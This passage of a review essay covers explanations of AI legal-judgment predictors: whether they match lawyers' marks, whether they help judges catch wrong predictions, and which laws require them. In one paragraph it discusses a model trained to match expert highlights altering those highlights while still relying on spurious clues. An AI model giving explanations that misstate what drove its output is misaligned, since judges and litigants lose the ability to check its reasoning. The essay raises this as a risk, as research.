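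Real legal disagreement was harder to detect. Xu and colleagues expected the lawyers to agree less on cases where the Strasbourg judges had split, but they agreed more, with an average kappa of 0.34 on those cases and 0.22 on the others. This is possibly because later cases had settled the law by the time the lawyers read these ones. The lawyers also agreed more about which words were relevant when they predicted different outcomes than when they predicted the same one. They explained that they could pick the same facts and interpret them differently.

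The researchers then compared the lawyers with six versions of a BERT classifier, using integrated gradients. The models' kappa was between 0.11 and 0.12 with Ichim and between 0.09 and 0.10 with the professor. These scores are far below a perfect score, but the lawyers' kappa with each other was only 0.24, so no model could be expected to match both of them closely.

Three of the models also received the text of the article in question. This raised their macro-F1 for prediction from about 76 to 81 but left their agreement with the lawyers almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be "right for the wrong reasons". That is plausible, but the same result could occur if integrated gradients explained both kinds of model poorly.

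### When lawyers agree more

Two lawyers and 40 cases are too few to show how often human rights lawyers disagree. The Swiss annotators agreed much more. On the German cases, 64% to 82% of the text marked by either of two annotators was marked by both. The Swiss figures do not correct for chance, and they include mentions of the lower court, which are easy to find. The annotators had also read the court's reasons, and lawyers may well agree more about which facts a court used than they would, before the ruling, about which facts should matter.

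*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) points out that many studies of legal texts use only one annotator or don't report agreement between annotators, so they can't show whether lawyers agree on the grounds. In PredEx, the Indian dataset on which Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, a single annotator first reviewed each document and a senior panel settled any doubts, according to *Legal Judgment Reimagined*. Settling doubts this way gives researchers one answer to score against, but the score doesn't show which answers were in dispute.

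In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) had two lawyers judge whether 1,015 passages from French civil judgments applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. The lawyers disagreed on 339 passages (kappa = 0.33). The study kept the disputed passages, and a third lawyer decided them. Many of the disputes were about whether the court was applying a rule or just describing the facts or a party's claims.

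The best combination of models made two thirds of its false alarms on disputed passages. Evenly spread errors would have produced a similar share, because 56% of all the passages that did not apply the article were disputed, but the pattern held for every model tested. A wrong answer on a disputed passage may also be one that a competent lawyer had given.

The researchers had chosen hard passages, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had classified as applying the article. They also gave the two lawyers 100 passages that o3 had classified as not applying it, and the lawyers agreed with each other on 98. Lawyers can therefore disagree often about borderline passages and still agree on almost all irrelevant ones.

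Lawyers also agree more when an explanation gives them more law to assess. In *NyayaRAG* (2025), experts rated written explanations of predictions in Indian cases. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was below 0.35 when the system had received only the facts or poor-quality text, and higher when it had richer legal material. Newer language models can sometimes detect doubtful questions too. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models were less certain about questions on judicial opinions when three human annotators disagreed about the answer.

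### Should an explanation look right to a lawyer?

If a model relies on the word "represented", an explanation that highlights it would score zero against expert marks, but it would correctly show that nobody should trust the model. A poor match is therefore a reason to investigate the model, and it counts against the explanation only if the model did not rely on the highlighted text.

Editing the facts and rerunning the model helps to show whether the model or the explanation is at fault. K.I.'s lawyer, for example, could change the dates of K.I.'s appeals. The experts' marks suggest which facts to edit.

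A good match needs the same check, because it could come from the position of the passages, as the Indian results suggest, or from selecting facts that every lawyer finds natural but the model barely used. The lawyer who rejected most of the extracted selections in the study by Namazov and colleagues also judged whether the passages made a legal case, not whether they had moved the prediction.

This makes it risky to train models to match experts. A developer could penalize the model whenever its highlights differ from a lawyer's marks, but the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty might be to change its highlights while still relying on the old clues. Brandl and colleagues' rationale designs matched the reference passages better than an ordinary model did, but they didn't treat the two groups of states any more equally. Training Chalkidis and colleagues' model with the judges' own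 references to the facts did not even improve its match with the lawyer.

Expert marks could still help a model learn which facts matter. The label "violation" does not identify the facts behind it, so training on labels alone does not favor the slow appeals over a stock sentence that predicts equally well. Testing the model on cases where the clue it used to rely on suggests the wrong outcome should show whether the training worked. For Santosh and colleagues' Strasbourg models, a simple test would be to add "represented" to the facts again and see whether the retrained model still changes its prediction.

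A court that wanted to use expert marks could ask several lawyers to mark the same cases and keep all their marks. It could then treat a model's highlight as defensible if any lawyer had marked that passage, and investigate highlights on passages that no lawyer had marked. This would allow for disagreement over whether K.I.'s detention or his slow appeals mattered more, and would still flag a highlight on the word "represented".

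## Do explanations help judges and lawyers catch wrong predictions?

An explanation that looks right to a lawyer can make a wrong prediction harder to reject. Suppose a predictor wrongly outputs "no violation" for K.I. and highlights three paragraphs that Russia's lawyers might have chosen. A judge who finds those paragraphs convincing may accept the mistake more readily than one who saw only the prediction.

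An explanation is useful in court only if readers accept right predictions and reject wrong ones more often with it than without it. Readers can like an explanation, understand it and trust the system more because of it, yet be no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who responded had already used at least one AI tool in their judicial work.

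### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Imagine 100 cases with two possible outcomes each, in which the predictor is right 80 times. The figures for the readers are invented:

| What readers receive | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Prediction and a persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |
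| Prediction and a revealing explanation | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation improves the readers' overall accuracy, although they catch six fewer mistakes. It only makes them more trusting, which helps here because this predictor is usually right. In a set of hard cases where half the predictions were wrong, the same acceptance rates would lower the readers' accuracy from 62.5% to 55%.

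A better score subtracts the share of wrong predictions that readers accept from the share of right ones:

discrimination = share of right predictions accepted − share of wrong predictions accepted

The difference is 0.25 (0.75 − 0.50) for the prediction alone, 0.10 (0.90 − 0.80) with the persuasive explanation, and 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) with the revealing one. Few studies with lawyers report the numbers needed to calculate this difference.

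### Highlights save time

Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues ran one of the few tests of highlights taken from an outcome predictor, reported in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (2021). They trained a neural network to predict legal decisions and used its attention weights to highlight the case text. In a trial with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably make their decisions faster or more accurate. A trial of that size could miss a small benefit, and another way of computing the highlights might have worked better.

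Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, preferred a design closer to a factor model. For disputes over internet domain names, separate models detect 46 factual features in the text, such as whether the domain name contains the complainant's whole trademark. Another model then predicts the outcome from those features. Unlike a highlight, this design could show a complainant with a weak case which facts were missing. But Branting called the research on what people without lawyers need from such systems "woefully deficient", so this advantage is still a reasonable guess.

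Highlights did save time in a larger experiment on a different task. For *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) recruited 206 law students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answered questions about them. Some received AI highlights, some a one-sentence AI summary, some both and some neither. Highlights alone cut the average time from about 22 minutes to under 16, while accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. The summary alone saved no time, and students who received both were slower than those who received only highlights.

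The highlights marked the words that had most influenced the model's summaries, so no student was checking a predicted outcome. The students also never had to deal with bad summaries, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both judged ready to publish. The summaries of 58 out of 100 randomly chosen complaints met that standard. The experiment therefore shows that good highlights can save time, but it didn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

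Highlights might lead readers to skip the rest of a document. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, tested this by recording which text was on the students' screens each second. Students with a summary and highlights divided their time among the parts of each complaint much as students with only the summary did. This is mildly reassuring. But the students had a reason to search the whole document because they had to answer detailed questions about it, which a judge reading a prediction such as "dismissal, 90%" would not have to do.

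### When researchers measure confidence instead

In several studies, lawyers gave their opinion of an explanation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective* (Górski and Ramakrishna, 2021), legal professionals judged the accuracy of highlights from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM for a model that classified legal texts. They then described what they would want from an AI system that makes legal decisions. This pilot study is useful for designing a display, but a lawyer who looks at a highlight can judge only its plausibility, meaning whether it seems sensible. The advocates who rated Vichara's written explanations could also judge only plausibility.

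In *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies*, Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022) describe a model that suggests how much an Italian judge should reduce a business tenant's rent because of Covid-19. They trained it on 557 rulings that a panel of 30 judges gave on invented cases. Its suggestions differed from the judges' figures by about 11 percentage points on average.

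In a survey, 138 people with a legal background read an invented case and the model's suggestion, then rated their confidence in the suggestion. They rated it again after seeing the three features with the highest SHAP scores. The judges' confidence rose markedly, while some other groups' confidence hardly changed. Judges also found it useful to see how changing the facts would change the suggestion, rating this 4.25 out of 5.

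Parton and colleagues count the rise in confidence as support for their approach, but it could equally be a sign that judges would trust wrong suggestions too. The most important features across the whole model were the tenant's lost income, the support the tenant had received and the monthly rent. Any judge would expect those to matter, and they would look just as sensible beside a suggestion that was 20 points too high. To find out whether the SHAP scores helped, the researchers would have had to show the judges some bad suggestions as well.

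### Reviewing debt cases with an assistant

The most informative recent experiment tested a tool that checks case files rather than predicting judgments. In California, companies that buy unpaid debts ask courts for default judgments against people who have not responded to the lawsuit. Court staff have a few minutes per file to check about a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 100 cases in which a court had granted such a judgment. Four had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 37 had errors that the company should have had to correct first.

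Their assistant retrieves the relevant pages of a file, and a language model picks out quotes and tables from them. A program searches the original documents for each quote and discards any it can't find. The language model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for a requirement, with an explanation that cites the remaining quotes. The reader can click on a citation to see the source page.

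Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. This produced 217 pairs of reviews, with half of the reviews done with the assistant and half without it. The assistant raised average accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. The students' confidence rose only slightly, possibly by chance.

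The table shows the four requirements with the most defects. The counts are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Requirement | Defects caught, without → with the assistant | Valid files wrongly rejected, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 → 34 of 35 | about 44 → 24 |
| Debtor's address | 18 → 16 of 24 | about 25 → 11 |
| Request matches the complaint | 11 → 18 of 19 | about 14 → 20 |
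| Amount of the debt | 14 → 13 of 17 | about 27 → 10 |

Students with the assistant were more accurate mostly because they wrongly rejected fewer valid files. They caught many more defects on only one requirement, where they also rejected more valid files. On two others they caught slightly fewer, though a difference of one or two cases means little. The experiment's rules may also have exaggerated the assistant's benefit. Any requirement a student had not reached after ten minutes counted as satisfied, so slower students without help would have automatically missed any defects there.

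These results concern defects in the files. A court would also need to know how often students followed the assistant when it was wrong, which Worledge and colleagues do not report. For most requirements, students with the assistant were at least as accurate as the assistant by itself, which suggests that they corrected some of its mistakes. No group received the recommendations without the quotes, so the benefit could have come from the recommendations alone.

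Still, there is good reason to think the quotes helped. Worledge and colleagues draw on work by Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer. A quoted bank statement does this, because the reader can compare the date of the last payment with the date in the complaint without searching 55 pages for it. A highlight on K.I.'s slow appeals helps a lawyer find the dates, but doesn't let them verify that the Court will find a breach. A box in a factor model marked "delay not attributable to the state" is in between, because a lawyer can check it against the file but may have to argue about it.

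### Following advice and ignoring it

Experiments outside the courts suggest that explanations can make people follow bad advice. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations like those from LIME and SHAP increase reliance on wrong recommendations. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a repost of a Computerworld article, describes a test in which people reviewing proposals for innovations deferred to wrong AI decisions more often when the AI gave a written explanation. In a small student thesis on Covid-19 patients, Orlowska found that ten clinicians generally trusted the explanations and followed explained predictions 86% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show over-reliance, because following a correct prediction is not a mistake. Every tool in the study gave explanations, so the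 clinicians might have followed predictions without explanations just as often.

None of these people were judges, and judges who receive risk scores seem to do the opposite. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research on such scores, finds that they have at most a very modest effect on decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In one study, the scores' influence shrank over time. These findings are evidence against the assumption that judges will follow any machine. But a risk score is usually just a number, and a judge who ignores a number might still be swayed by a well-written explanation.

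Judges who often override a system are not necessarily overriding it when it is wrong. Nielsen and colleagues describe research on Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing. The judges departed from the scores to be more lenient towards young defendants and less lenient towards black ones. An explanation might help a judge override wrong predictions, but it could also give the judge an excuse to override predictions they dislike.

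### What makes a decision seem fair

Members of the public can't usually check a prediction, so researchers ask them whether it seems fair. In *Explaining Models* (2019), participants read about a defendant and predicted whether that person would commit another crime. They then saw a program's prediction, meant to help a judge decide on bail, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the program had made it fairly. Each prediction came with one of four kinds of explanation:

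- how much each fact about the defendant counted
- how the program classified other people in the same demographic groups
- which changes to the facts would have altered the prediction
- a similar case from the past

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such research, reports that the first two kinds made people more confident that they understood the model and so more likely to call it fair. The other two were better at exposing unfair differences between individual cases. A court that chose explanations by how fair they made the model seem could therefore pick the kinds that are worse at exposing these differences.

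Other experiments in the review had mixed results. Greater transparency made algorithms seem fairer in one study and had no significant effect in another. In a third, explanations lowered perceived fairness when they showed that a division was uneven, and raised it when they showed that people had benefited equally. Useful explanations should work this way, raising or lowering people's ratings depending on what they reveal.

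People's reactions to an explanation may also depend on whether they can compare it with others. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a British study of perceived justice, tested this after its laboratory interviews suggested it. In one online experiment each person saw a single style of explanation, and in another people saw several. A litigant in K.I.'s position would receive only one explanation and would have no similar applicant's prediction to compare it with.

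If an explanation misdescribes the model, trusting it more harms the reader. An applicant who believes that a predictor properly weighed the slow appeals may drop a complaint that would have succeeded. The court would then receive fewer challenges and might conclude that the system worked.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could answer the main question by giving judges and lawyers real case files with some wrong predictions among the right ones. Each reader would belong to one of four groups:

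| Group | What it receives with the file |
|---|---|
| File only | Nothing |
| Bare prediction | The predicted outcome |
| Faithful explanation | The prediction and the passages that produced it |
| Plausible explanation | The prediction and the passages a lawyer thinks support it best |

The files would have to contain the documents that existed before the decision, not just a summary of the facts. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon found in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* that people, with or without legal training, cannot classify verdicts accurately from the facts alone, so readers given only the facts can't be expected to catch a predictor's mistakes.

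Somebody also has to decide which predictions are wrong. The California audit showed that the court's own decision is a doubtful standard. Worledge and colleagues instead used the majority view of three trained reviewers, and a study here could use the majority view of a panel of experienced lawyers. Cases that divide the panel would be better left out of the main comparison, because rejecting a prediction that half of the panel supports doesn't show good judgement.

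The faithful explanations are the hardest part to produce, since the usual highlighting methods may not show what a model relied on. Researchers could get around this by building in a known cause of error. They could train a predictor on cases in which an irrelevant clue, such as the name of the lower court, usually matches the outcome, and then pick test files where the clue suggests the wrong outcome. They could change the name and rerun the model to confirm that the name caused the mistake. The faithful explanation would highlight the name, while the plausible one would highlight passages of about the same length that look legally relevant.

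Some of the correct predictions should also depend on the clue, because a reader who sees that a prediction rests on the name of a court may reject it even though the outcome is correct. The experiment should measure how often this happens. It should also include some of the model's ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a delay that a reader has to calculate from two dates, because these may be much harder to spot than a highlighted court name.

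The number of readers depends on the size of the effect. Suppose people reject half of the wrong predictions without an explanation and 65% with a faithful one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group must give about

7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166

answers on wrong predictions. If each reader saw twelve files with three wrong predictions, that would take 56 readers per group, or 224 in total. The true number would be somewhat higher, because answers from the same reader tend to resemble each other. Nielsen and colleagues recruited nearly that many law students, but finding as many judges would be difficult.

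Each reader should stay in the same group throughout the trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) considers whether judges follow recommendations more readily when they receive them in a larger share of their cases. If so, a trial that gave each judge advice in only a few cases would underestimate the advice's influence in a court that used it every day. The time limit should also be realistic. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the Californian staff may have as little as four minutes per case, which leaves little time to question a convincing paragraph.

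## What the law demands of a machine's reasons in court

Some courts and arbitration bodies already use software that scores defendants, finds similar cases or drafts decisions. Some of the laws that govern them require an official to justify the *decision*, while others require someone to explain how the *system* works or why it produced a certain output. A court can fully comply with one of these duties and still fail the other.

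### Systems in use, and who signs

The best-known example is the risk score in American sentencing. A COMPAS report gives scores from 1 to 10 to the judge, who decides the sentence, but the vendor keeps secret how it weighs the defendant's answers. Other tools have public scoring methods. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial, adds up points for nine published factors, so a defence lawyer can recalculate the score by hand.

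Chinese courts use a wider range of tools. Some retrieve similar cases, and some warn judges when a proposed sentence is far from the usual range. In 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a large language model system that also helps draft judgments. The explanation a judge gets is the list of similar cases or the draft's own reasoning. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that bars AI from deciding in a judge's place and treats its output as reference material. The judges sign the judgment and are responsible for it.

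The American Arbitration Association went further in November 2025, when it launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, assesses the merits and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. Volokh would accept written reasons of this kind from a machine, but American courts almost never set aside an arbitral award because its legal reasoning is wrong. The losing side therefore has less chance to challenge the reasons than it would after a court judgment, and relies heavily on the arbitrator to read the draft carefully.

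A person signs in all these cases and so becomes answerable for the result, but the signature does not show how much they relied on the machine.

### The duty to give reasons

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that this includes a reasoned judgment. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), an officer convicted of disclosing military secrets received the full judgment only after the deadline for stating his grounds of appeal. The Court found a violation because national courts must state their grounds clearly enough for the losing party to appeal effectively.

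The duty to give reasons does not require a court to answer every argument, and an appeal court may adopt the lower court's reasons. But in *Helle v. Finland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights added that a court which adopts someone else's reasons must have addressed the essential issues itself. The same principle would presumably apply to a judge who signs a machine's draft. Article 6 does not obviously forbid signing such a draft, provided the judge has really considered the case.

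Juries usually give no reasons, which *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) allows if other safeguards let the accused understand the verdict. In Taxquet's trial, the jury answered 32 short questions, only four of which concerned him, and the Court held that he could not have known why the jury convicted him. The Court did not ask how the jurors had actually reasoned. Article 6 thus requires reasons that a party can understand and a higher court can check for legal soundness, but not a faithful record of how anyone reached the decision.

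K.I. could not have relied on Article 6 against his expulsion, because the Strasbourg court held in *Maaouia v. France* (2000) that the article does not cover decisions to deport foreigners. In his detention appeals, he could have relied on Article 5 § 4, which has similar guarantees of a fair procedure. The court's own duty to give reasons comes from Article 45 of the Convention.

### What a credit agency had to explain

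European Union law comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation. With exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice, which is separate from the Strasbourg court, interpreted those words in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency relied on trade secrecy to avoid explaining the assessment.

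The judges held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the agency used and how. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much a change in the data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

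The ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible story about a different procedure is not enough. Because the ruling also rejects raw formulas, neither is an accurate account that nobody can use. The ruling doesn't require the reasons to be legally sound. If the agency had given the customer a low score for a bad reason, a truthful explanation would have had to state that reason.

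Several obstacles stand between this ruling and a litigant who wants to know why a predictor scored a case badly:

- Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and a judge normally stands between the prediction and the judgment.
- Criminal courts fall under a separate directive, whose right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions.
- Data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial role, so only other courts could enforce the right.

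In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If judges almost always followed a predictor, a litigant could argue that its predictions are automated decisions too. This would be difficult to prove, because the judgment would not show how strongly the judge had relied on the prediction.

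### The AI Act and its moving dates

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, or if they are used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. A judgment predictor that a judge consults would normally fall within this category. One that a lawyer uses to advise a client would not, because the category covers only systems used by courts or on their behalf. The Act exempts tools from this category if they detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human assessment. This exemption might cover something like the Chinese sentencing alerts, unless the tool profiles individuals.

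Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its user, here the court, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. Both articles protect the litigant only indirectly, by helping the judge understand and oversee the system.

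*Article 86* gives someone who suffers an adverse decision that a court took on the basis of a high-risk system's output the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The wording covers both kinds of explanation but requires less about the system. Suppose a court told K.I. that the judge had consulted a predictor, that it had output "no violation", and that the judge had rejected his claim for the following legal reasons. The court would have described the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the predictor had output "no violation". A stricter reading is possible, since it is hard to call an explanation of a system's role meaningful if it leaves this out, and the question remains open.

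All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the main duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

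The Act will apply to a system already on the market before that date only if its developer later changes the design significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Once a vendor has lawfully sold one copy, further copies of the same design get the same grace period. A court could therefore install an unchanged 2027 predictor in 2029 and not have to meet the requirements until August 2030.

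Article 86 still takes effect on 2 August 2026, the general start date, which the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* leaves unchanged. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is postponed to December 2027, so a court could reply that no system is legally high-risk, and that no one can use Article 86, until then. The grace period also exempts the operators of older systems from the whole Act, not just Articles 13 and 14. On that reading, which seems the stronger one, a litigant could have to wait until 2030 for an explanation of a predictor that a court is using now.

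Article 26 requires those who use such systems to tell people when the systems are used in decisions about them, but that duty is also postponed. Until it applies, a litigant may not know that one was used or think to ask about it.

### Loomis: a secret method, with warnings

In *State v. Loomis*, the defendant relied on an older principle of American law that a court may not sentence someone based on information the person has had no chance to see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis and the judge had received the same report, and that neither knew how COMPAS weighed the answers. The court added that Loomis could check that the answers about his criminal record were correct.

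Under this reasoning, a defendant may correct the inputs to the score but has no right to challenge how the system calculates the score from them. Loomis could have pointed out a wrongly recorded arrest, but he could not have objected that the formula gave too much weight to his age.

The court restricted how judges may use the score instead. It may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also warn the judge of five things:

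- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet completed a study to check the scores on Wisconsin's population.
- The developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

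The warnings describe the tool in general, so they explain neither Loomis's score nor his sentence. They are also hard to act on, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased against minorities does not learn by how much, or whether it matters for the defendant in court. The duty to give independent reasons is a stronger safeguard, but it has the same weakness as Article 6, because a judge persuaded by a score of 9 can give the seriousness of the offence as the reason instead.

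### The evidence rule that stalled

The United States nearly adopted a stricter standard in its rules of evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting software output through a technician who ran the software but knows nothing about its method. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such output.

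The committee responsible published a first version for comment in August 2025. Furman (2026) describes mixed responses in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already real, especially in criminal cases, while others saw nothing yet to fix. Most commentators found the phrase "machine-generated" too broad. Some wanted an expert in every case, and others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

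The committee's redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Under the committee's draft note to the rule, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown its method to be reliable. The party could overcome this with an expert who describes how developers trained the system and uses validation studies to show that it rarely errs. The committee thus prefers an explanation but would accept well-tested performance instead, a compromise that might satisfy both supporters and critics of explanations.

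Under the note, a judge should also consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether an auditor could reproduce the output. The judge should also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, and whether that party has received as much information as a human expert would have to disclose. COMPAS, as used in Loomis's case, would have done poorly on most of these points.

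None of this is law. The committee decided in May 2026 to study the redraft further instead of publishing it for comment, and the senior rules committee agreed in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. A symposium was scheduled for October, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* shows that the agenda included whether a rule was needed at all. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

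Even if it passed, Rule 707 would rarely apply to the systems discussed here. The federal evidence rules do not govern sentencing or bail hearings, where American judges see most risk scores. The rules cover evidence that parties present, so they would not apply to a predictor that a judge consults privately. American courts also generally refuse to hear experts on how a judge should decide a legal question, and they would probably exclude a machine's forecast of the judgment too. The draft is more useful as a checklist for any court considering buying a predictor.

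### Rules that keep the machine out

Some laws restrict what a predictor may do rather than require it to explain itself. In March 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Companies may still predict French judgments from the facts of a case, but not from the judge's identity.

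The French ban makes it harder to detect whether a model's predictions depend on who the judge is. A model trained on judgments without names could still pick up clues to the judge's identity, such as the court or a habitual turn of phrase. A researcher testing for this would compare results judge by judge, which could break the law.

Under a broader rule in France's data protection act, no court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may be based on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. A French judge could not base a sentence on a score like COMPAS, however well anyone explained it.

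The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted one of the strictest court policies on AI in July 2025. Judges in the state's district courts may not use AI tools to reach any finding, order or judgment. For other tasks they may use only approved tools, and the courts must record each use, including how a person checked the output. Milder guidance for judges in England and Wales advises against relying on AI for legal analysis and makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name.

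Policies like Kerala's remove the need to explain predictions by barring them from influencing the outcome of a case. But these policies depend on judges obeying them, and a judge who consults a chatbot at home about a difficult case leaves no trace in the court's records.

### Matching explanations to duties

The table compares the main duties with the three kinds of explanation. It assumes that each rule applies to the predictor, which is often doubtful.

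| Rule | What it calls for | Highlighted passage | Written reason | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6 of the Convention | Intelligible legal grounds that a higher court can check | No | Yes, if a judge considers the case and adopts it | Partly: a judge must still justify the factors |
| GDPR Article 15 | An intelligible account of what the system actually did | Only if faithful, and rarely enough alone | Only if faithful | Yes, if it covers how the factors were found |
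| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Output that a judge can interpret and override | Helps, if tested | Helps, if tested | Yes, with the same condition |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Yes, if it covers both | Partly |
| *Loomis* | General warnings and the judge's independent reasons | Not required | Only the judge's own | Not required |
| Draft Rule 707 | Proof of reliability | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Helps, but still needs validation |

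A written reason can satisfy one duty and break another. If a language model cites K.I.'s slow appeals but its prediction did not depend on them, a judge who agrees that the appeals were slow could still adopt that reason for the judgment, but it would be a false account of the procedure "actually applied".

Highlights cannot replace a judge's reasons, but they fit the *Dun & Bradstreet* test better because they may show which data the system used. But most methods did so poorly in the tests by Namazov and colleagues that a court could hardly call such highlights an account of what the system did. The Luxembourg judges suggested telling people how a change in their data would alter the result, which is closer to editing a fact and rerunning the model than to highlighting.

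A factor model can show this directly, and its rules are legal rules that a judge can cite and a party can dispute. But if a language model decides which factors are present, the explanation would not show why the software marked the delay as "not attributable to the state". If a person confirmed each factor against the file and gave reasons for the disputed ones, that would meet much of what both Article 6 and the GDPR require.

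The hardest case for these rules is a judge who privately reads a model's prediction of "dismissal, 90%" and then writes a well-reasoned judgment alone. The judgment satisfies the duty to give reasons, the decision is not solely automated, and the AI Act's main duties do not yet apply. The litigant's best argument may come from *Krčmář v. Czech Republic* (2000), in which the Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 6 because judges had gathered documents themselves and relied on them without showing them to the parties.

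A government could answer that reading a prediction is like reading a law journal, which judges may do without telling anyone, but the comparison is weak if the prediction concerns the case itself and offers no legal argument. *Krčmář* would support a right to see the prediction and comment on it, but not necessarily a right to an explanation of how the model produced it. K.I.'s lawyer could invoke neither right without knowing that the judge had used a predictor, so a record of each use, like the one Kerala requires, matters even where a court allows predictions.
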